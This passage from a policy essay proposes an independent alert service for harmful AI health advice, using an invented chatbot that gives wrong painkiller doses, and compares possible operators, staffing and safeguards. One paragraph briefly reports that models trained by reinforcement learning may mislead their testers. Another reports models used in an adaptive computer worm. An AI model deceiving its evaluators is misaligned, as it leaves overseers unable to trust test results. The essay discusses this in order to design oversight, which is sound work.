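Fewer wrong answers should lead to fewer overdoses, but an outsider may never be able to prove that they did. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

Hospital records could help if the effect was large. Suppose hospitals treat 100 Exampol overdoses a day, and the chatbot is responsible for two of them. Over 30 days, the fix would prevent about 60 cases out of 3,000. Two such months would differ by more than 60 cases by chance alone over 40% of the time, so nobody could detect the improvement. If the chatbot was responsible for 20 overdoses a day, the drop of 600 would be obvious.

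Asking patients where they got the dose would narrow the search. But the alert, like a newspaper story, would prompt people to report more cases (notoriety bias), so analysts should count cases by the date of the conversation with the chatbot.

Experts can disagree even when they have good data on harm. In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In a 2014 *BMJ* paper, Christine Lu and colleagues estimated that antidepressant use among American adolescents was 31% lower in the second year after the warnings than expected from the earlier trend. Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22% higher than expected, which they took as a sign of more suicide attempts. They found no change in deaths by suicide.

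Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because they include accidents and miss attempts by other means. They also said that other national data showed no similar rise. The fall in prescribing is much better established than any effect on suicidal behaviour, good or bad. The dispute is a reason for an alert service to choose its measure of harm before it publishes, and to look for people the warning might hurt.

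Whoever issues the alert should also decide in advance what would count as success. *Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation* notes that there is no established threshold for success even for official action on medicines.

### Updating, correcting, withdrawing and closing an alert

Readers need to know whether a change to an alert means that the danger has passed or that the outside body made a mistake. Four labels would cover most cases:

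| Label | When to use it | Dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Updated | The warning stands, but there is something new to report | On 7 April the developer still expects to release its fix on the 9th |
| Corrected | Part of the alert was wrong | Someone filed ExampleChat's answers under the pharmacy assistant, which had always given the right dose |
| Withdrawn | The central claim was wrong | The pharmacist used an old leaflet, and the limit is now twelve |
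| Closed | The flaw was real, and new tests no longer find it | Both sets of wordings pass, 3,000 trials in all |

A corrected alert should show the old wording, the new wording and the date. The body should send the correction to everyone who received the original, including regulators and news sites, and update the status in the machine-readable version. It should leave a withdrawn alert online with a clear notice that it has been withdrawn, because copies will keep circulating and people will look for an explanation.

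Before closing an alert, the body needs a clean test, but it should also check the pharmacy's assistant before dose answers resume, and keep the advice for people who asked before the fix. The closing notice could read: "We found no wrong doses in 3,000 tests between 10 and 24 April. Follow the packet if you asked ExampleChat about Exampol before 9 April." It shouldn't include the word "safe", since rarer errors could remain. The daily tests should continue, and if the wrong dose reappears, the body can reopen the alert under the same number.

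### What a false alarm costs

Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, shows how overstating a risk can do harm. The FDA had good reason to investigate reports of psychiatric side effects, and it issued warnings and then changed the label. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that use of the drug in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38.0%. The FDA took about seven years to remove its boxed warning, which it did in 2016 after a trial of more than 8,000 smokers indicated that the risk was lower than suspected. Some people who avoided the drug in the meantime probably went on smoking.

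If the Exampol alert was wrong, some users might take too little of a medicine they need, or stop using a chatbot that was answering correctly. The developer would lose customers and spend engineers' time looking for a fault that didn't exist. The pharmacy would have turned off a useful service. The outside body might face a lawsuit, and fewer people would believe its next alert.

Even a careful service should expect to make this mistake. If it publishes ten alerts a year and each has a 95% chance of being right, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. At 99%, the chance is still about one in ten. More testing would reduce this risk, but if the flaw was real, each extra day would mean another 2,000 wrong doses. The service should therefore write its withdrawal notice and choose who will approve it before publishing its first alert.

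## Who should run an alert service

The outside body in the painkiller example needs money, legal standing and someone with the authority to publish. A regulator, a government institute, an industry group or a charity could do the job, and Wei and Heim offer a way to compare them. They examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used these cases and the research literature to identify seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The right-hand column contains suggested answers for an alert service.

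| Choice | Options | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for harm | Learning, although a public warning also hurts the company it names |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone can report, to a body that can't punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety first, with security flaws going to CERT/CC as well |
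| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, since an outside body can't compel anyone |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous option |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Public disclosure, and sharing with regulators who can act |

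An alert service has strong reason to accept reports of near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If chatbot failures are similar, a service that accepted only reports of injury would lose about four-fifths of its evidence.

### Learning from failures and punishing them

Few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy chain notices that its assistant is telling customers to take twelve tablets. The engineer may not report it if the report would go to an agency that can fine the chain. In a survey of healthcare staff, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. American aviation dealt with this by having NASA,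 which can't punish pilots, collect their reports.

Evidence also supports punishment. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there didn't report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. Society probably needs both kinds of system, and Wei and Heim suggest running them separately.

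A neutral operator doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. For the aviation reporting system, the FAA sought the industry's support by involving it early in the design.

An alert service can't fine anyone, but naming a product may cost its developer more than a fine would. The service can base each alert on its own tests instead of using tips as evidence. If an engineer at a pharmacy sends a tip about the pharmacy's assistant, the testers can ask the assistant the same questions and publish its answers. This works for faults that any customer could see, such as a wrong dose, but not for those that appear only in the company's logs.

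### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and many accidents on roads, railways and water. It can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or write a rule. Wei and Heim believe that its lack of these powers, its openness to outside experts and its distance from politics make companies more willing to work with it.

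To collect evidence, the Board's investigators can enter an accident site, take the wreckage and flight recorders, copy records and issue subpoenas. An alert service without similar powers could copy the Board's methods but would often lack the evidence to use them on.

The US National Transportation Safety Board names organisations with relevant technical knowledge as "parties" to an investigation. After an air crash these usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by law. The parties' engineers help establish the facts, but a party can't send lawyers or insurers to represent it. Parties can propose findings, but the Board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. Parties also agree not to publicise the investigation without permission. In 2018 the Board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in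 California after the company released information about it.

The alert service could give developers a similar role. ExampleChat's engineers could point out that a tester had used the wrong settings, but they would have no vote on whether to publish.

At the end of an investigation, or earlier if the danger is urgent, the Board sends recommendations to named organisations and publishes their replies. The Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days, but private companies don't have to. The Board has long reported that recipients adopt roughly four in five of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that can't order anyone to comply, but the Board itself decides which responses are acceptable, and some take years.

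Companies can also ignore the Board's requests. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their automated driving systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but almost two and a half years later the Board's chairman said that Tesla still had not.

Two other features of the Board would be hard to reproduce. The first is legal protection. American law keeps the Board's reports on the causes of accidents out of lawsuits for damages, so a company can help with an investigation without the report being used against it in such a suit. A developer would have no such assurance about an alert from a charity. The second is political independence, which rests on law and custom and is weaker than it was. In May 2025 President Trump removed the Board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown.

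### Regulators and government institutes

A regulator with the right powers could order ExampleChat's developer to hand over its logs and stop the chatbot from giving doses. It would also receive reports that companies would not volunteer. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database.

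Companies can still exploit vague rules. When America's road safety regulator investigated possible defects, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the faults it had denied. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on its own work.

Coverage is a bigger problem for AI. The existing duties are narrow and fragmented, and Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the world's AI use falls outside all of them. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, criticise New York's law for selecting models by the resources needed to train them. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where it is used and which tools it can control. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm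 that changes its strategy as it spreads. The models' original developers might never see what such a worm did.

This is a good reason to extend reporting beyond the largest developers. An independent service might still not receive the missing reports, particularly if, as Matias and Zhang believe, New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and an alert service could provide part of it.

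The federal government has no regulator to run an alert service. The Super Intelligence Force has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

A government institute that tests models but doesn't regulate them seems well suited to running an alert service, but officials may be able to stop it from publishing. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. Earlier in 2026, administration officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented an executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It kept testing models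 internally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). CAISSI had no permanent head, and its $10 million annual allocation was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money, but critics feared that officials might alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry.

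The evidence about the reporting line comes from anonymous sources, and none of it shows that anyone changed a finding. But if officials can tell an institute to stop publishing, it can't promise to warn the public. Britain's AI Security Institute was still publishing in August, when it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, as Muncaster noted. So a government institute can do this work well, but perhaps only while ministers allow it.

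### An industry exchange

Companies are more likely to share a fault in confidence with other companies. According to the Linux Foundation, the draft of SAFE, the proposed exchange for incidents involving AI agents, provides for independent governance by people from across the AI industry and its users. Axios reported that independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure would take part alongside developers. According to Techzine, Nvidia, which launched the alliance behind SAFE, has stepped back so that the Linux Foundation can host it neutrally.

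These are sensible rules, but they apply only to companies that join. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance, so the exchange could have lacked information from two of the most important developers. Under the exchange's draft deadlines, members would have four business days to report an incident to it and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal and security limits. These deadlines are too long for a public warning, because the invented chatbot would give 60,000 wrong doses in 30 days.

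*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the head of the Super Intelligence Force could permit AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If the administration made membership compulsory, the organisation could cover companies that would never join a voluntary exchange, but its members would still share an interest in keeping embarrassing failures out of the news.

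### A non-profit with a hub around it

An independent non-profit can publish without asking a minister or a member company for permission, but it has no special access. Wei and Heim find that existing non-profit databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting systems other than independent databases.

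A hub could connect the non-profit with organisations that have more information or power. America's National Performance of Dams Program similarly combines records from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Without coordination, reporting can become fragmented, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

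The ratings below are judgements, and a well-run body of any type could do better than its row suggests.

| Operator | Speed | Access to data | Independence | Legal protection | Funding | Power to make anyone act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Often slow | Good where the law compels reports | Good from companies, less so from politicians | Strong | Taxes or fees | Strong within its remit |
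| Government institute | Fast if free to publish | Good while developers cooperate | Weak if politicians control publication | Strong | Taxes, which politicians can cut | Little |
| Industry exchange | Fast between members, slow to the public | Very good for members' incidents | Weak | Agreements between members | Members | Pressure from other members |
| Independent non-profit | Fast | Poor beyond public products and reports | Good if its donors have no stake | Weak | Donations, often insecure | Publicity |
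| Hub | Fast only if members can publish alone | Good if members share | Depends on its members | Depends on its members | Shared, so easy to neglect | Through members that have powers |

For a fault like the painkiller answers, a non-profit should probably issue the alert and a hub should pass it on, because the testers need little private information, and speed and freedom to publish matter a lot. The hub's members could agree on one report format and a named contact in each organisation. They should also agree that nobody can veto another member's alert, or every alert would have to wait for the most cautious member.

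Finding faults inside a company's own systems requires someone with deeper access. Brundage and colleagues propose outside auditors who could examine models, training records and internal decisions, and interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in the proposal.

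The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them. Auditors could still help an alert service if their contracts let them answer specific questions from it, such as how many people had asked about Exampol since the faulty update.

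### Objections to an outside service

An outside body should publish claims it can support with its own test conversations, and leave other claims to auditors and regulators. Critics could say that outsiders know too little to issue warnings. Matias and Zhang add that models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) have an incentive to mislead testers, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. This objection rules out some alerts. An outside body can't say whether ExampleChat's developer has adequate safety procedures, or what an agent did in a private system. But it can say that the public chatbot gave too high a dose in 18 of 600 tests, because it has the conversations.

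Donors could influence a service without mentioning a particular alert. If one foundation pays most of the salaries, staff may hesitate to criticise a company the foundation has invested in. This risk is serious in AI because some of the people most willing to fund safety work have also made money from AI companies. Limiting each donor's share and securing grants that last several years would help. A compulsory levy on developers would be more secure. Mandatory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in America, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar non-profit to oversee AI auditors. But a levy would need a law, which politicians could later change.

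A charity also needs attention to raise money, and a frightening alert gets more attention than a report that nothing was wrong. The temptation to publish frightening alerts can't be removed entirely, but the person who raises money shouldn't decide what to publish. The service should set its threshold for publishing in advance, and publish the number of cases it closes and withdraws alongside the number of alerts. It should never promise donors a certain number of alerts.

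Competitors may send in true reports about a rival and none about themselves. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St Jude Medical and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting that St Jude's share price would fall. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed security vulnerabilities in the company's equipment. Patients had reason to want the flaws fixed, whatever the finders' motive. An alert service should therefore accept a competitor's report, ask about the reporter's interests and test rival products with the same questions. It should also keep unpublished findings away from investors.

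### A minimum service

The following design is a proposal, sized for about ten alerts a year. It needs eight full-time staff.

| Role | Number | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|
| Triage officers | 2 | Either can open a case; both must agree to close one that involves an injury |
| Testers, including a lead | 3 | The lead decides whether the tests confirm the failure |
| Alert editor | 1 | Decides whether to publish, at what level and in what words, but only after the lead tester has confirmed the failure |
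| Engineer | 1 | Runs the reporting form, the records and the machine-readable alerts; has no say over their content |
| Director | 1 | Controls hiring and the budget; has no say over individual alerts |

Pharmacists, other experts and a lawyer would work by the hour. If each employee costs $120,000 a year with overheads, and experts, legal advice, insurance and test accounts cost another $500,000, the total is about $1.5 million, less than a sixth of CAISSI's allocation.

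Three testers working 35-hour weeks have 105 hours between them. Daily testing by hand would take about 29 of those hours, leaving about 76. A full investigation, which puts 600 questions to each of six products, would take 60 hours, so the service could run roughly one a week. If two serious cases came up at once, the triage officers would have to decide which to test first.

The board should appoint the alert editor for a fixed term and be able to dismiss them only for misconduct. It should be able to stop an alert only if the lawyer advises in writing that publication would be unlawful, and it should publish how often it does so. If someone challenges an alert after publication, an outside expert who didn't work on the case should decide whether to withdraw it, so that the people who produced the alert aren't judging their own work.

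Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest, and Brundage and colleagues want disclosure and cooling-off periods for auditors. For an alert service, the rules might be:

- The service takes no money, free accounts or computing credits from AI developers or deployers. It pays for its subscriptions like any other customer.
- No donor provides more than 20% of the budget. The service publishes every donor's name, and an alert discloses any donor's known stake in the company it names.
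- Staff, board members and experts hold no shares in companies whose products the service might test, or in their competitors.
- Nobody works on a case about a company that employed them in the previous two years. Staff who leave wait a year before joining a company they investigated.
- The developer can correct facts in a draft alert but can't approve the text.

The table gives target times for a harmful failure that users can avoid, with the dates from the painkiller case.

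| Step | Target | Painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report and set its urgency | The same day for an injury, otherwise two working days | Friday 20 March |
| Ask for the full conversation and try the question | The same day for an injury | Friday 20 March |
| Write the test plan and grading rule with an expert | Two days | 21–22 March |
| Test the products and grade the answers | Six days | 23–28 March |
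| Review the results, decide, and tell the developer, deployers and regulators | The next working day | Monday 30 March |
| Publish | One day after telling the developer | 10 am, Tuesday 31 March |
| Publish the first update | Seven days later | 7 April |

Eleven days from report to alert is quick for an organisation this small, but the chatbot would give 22,000 more wrong doses in that time. The service should have a faster route for errors that could be fatal. Testers would ask 200 ordinary questions straight away, which takes a little over three hours. If the chatbot fails 2% of the time, the testers have a 91% chance of getting at least two wrong answers. Two pharmacists would then grade the answers blind over the weekend and check the correct dose against the current official leaflet.

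On that timetable the service could tell the developer on Monday 23 March and warn the public on Tuesday the 24th, a week earlier. In the first alert, it would name only ExampleChat, describe the failure rate as uncertain and say that tests of the pharmacy's assistant were still under way. It could publish the results of all 600 tests in an update. Publishing early would probably raise the chance of a false alarm only slightly, because the most likely serious mistake is using an outdated leaflet, which 400 more questions wouldn't reveal.
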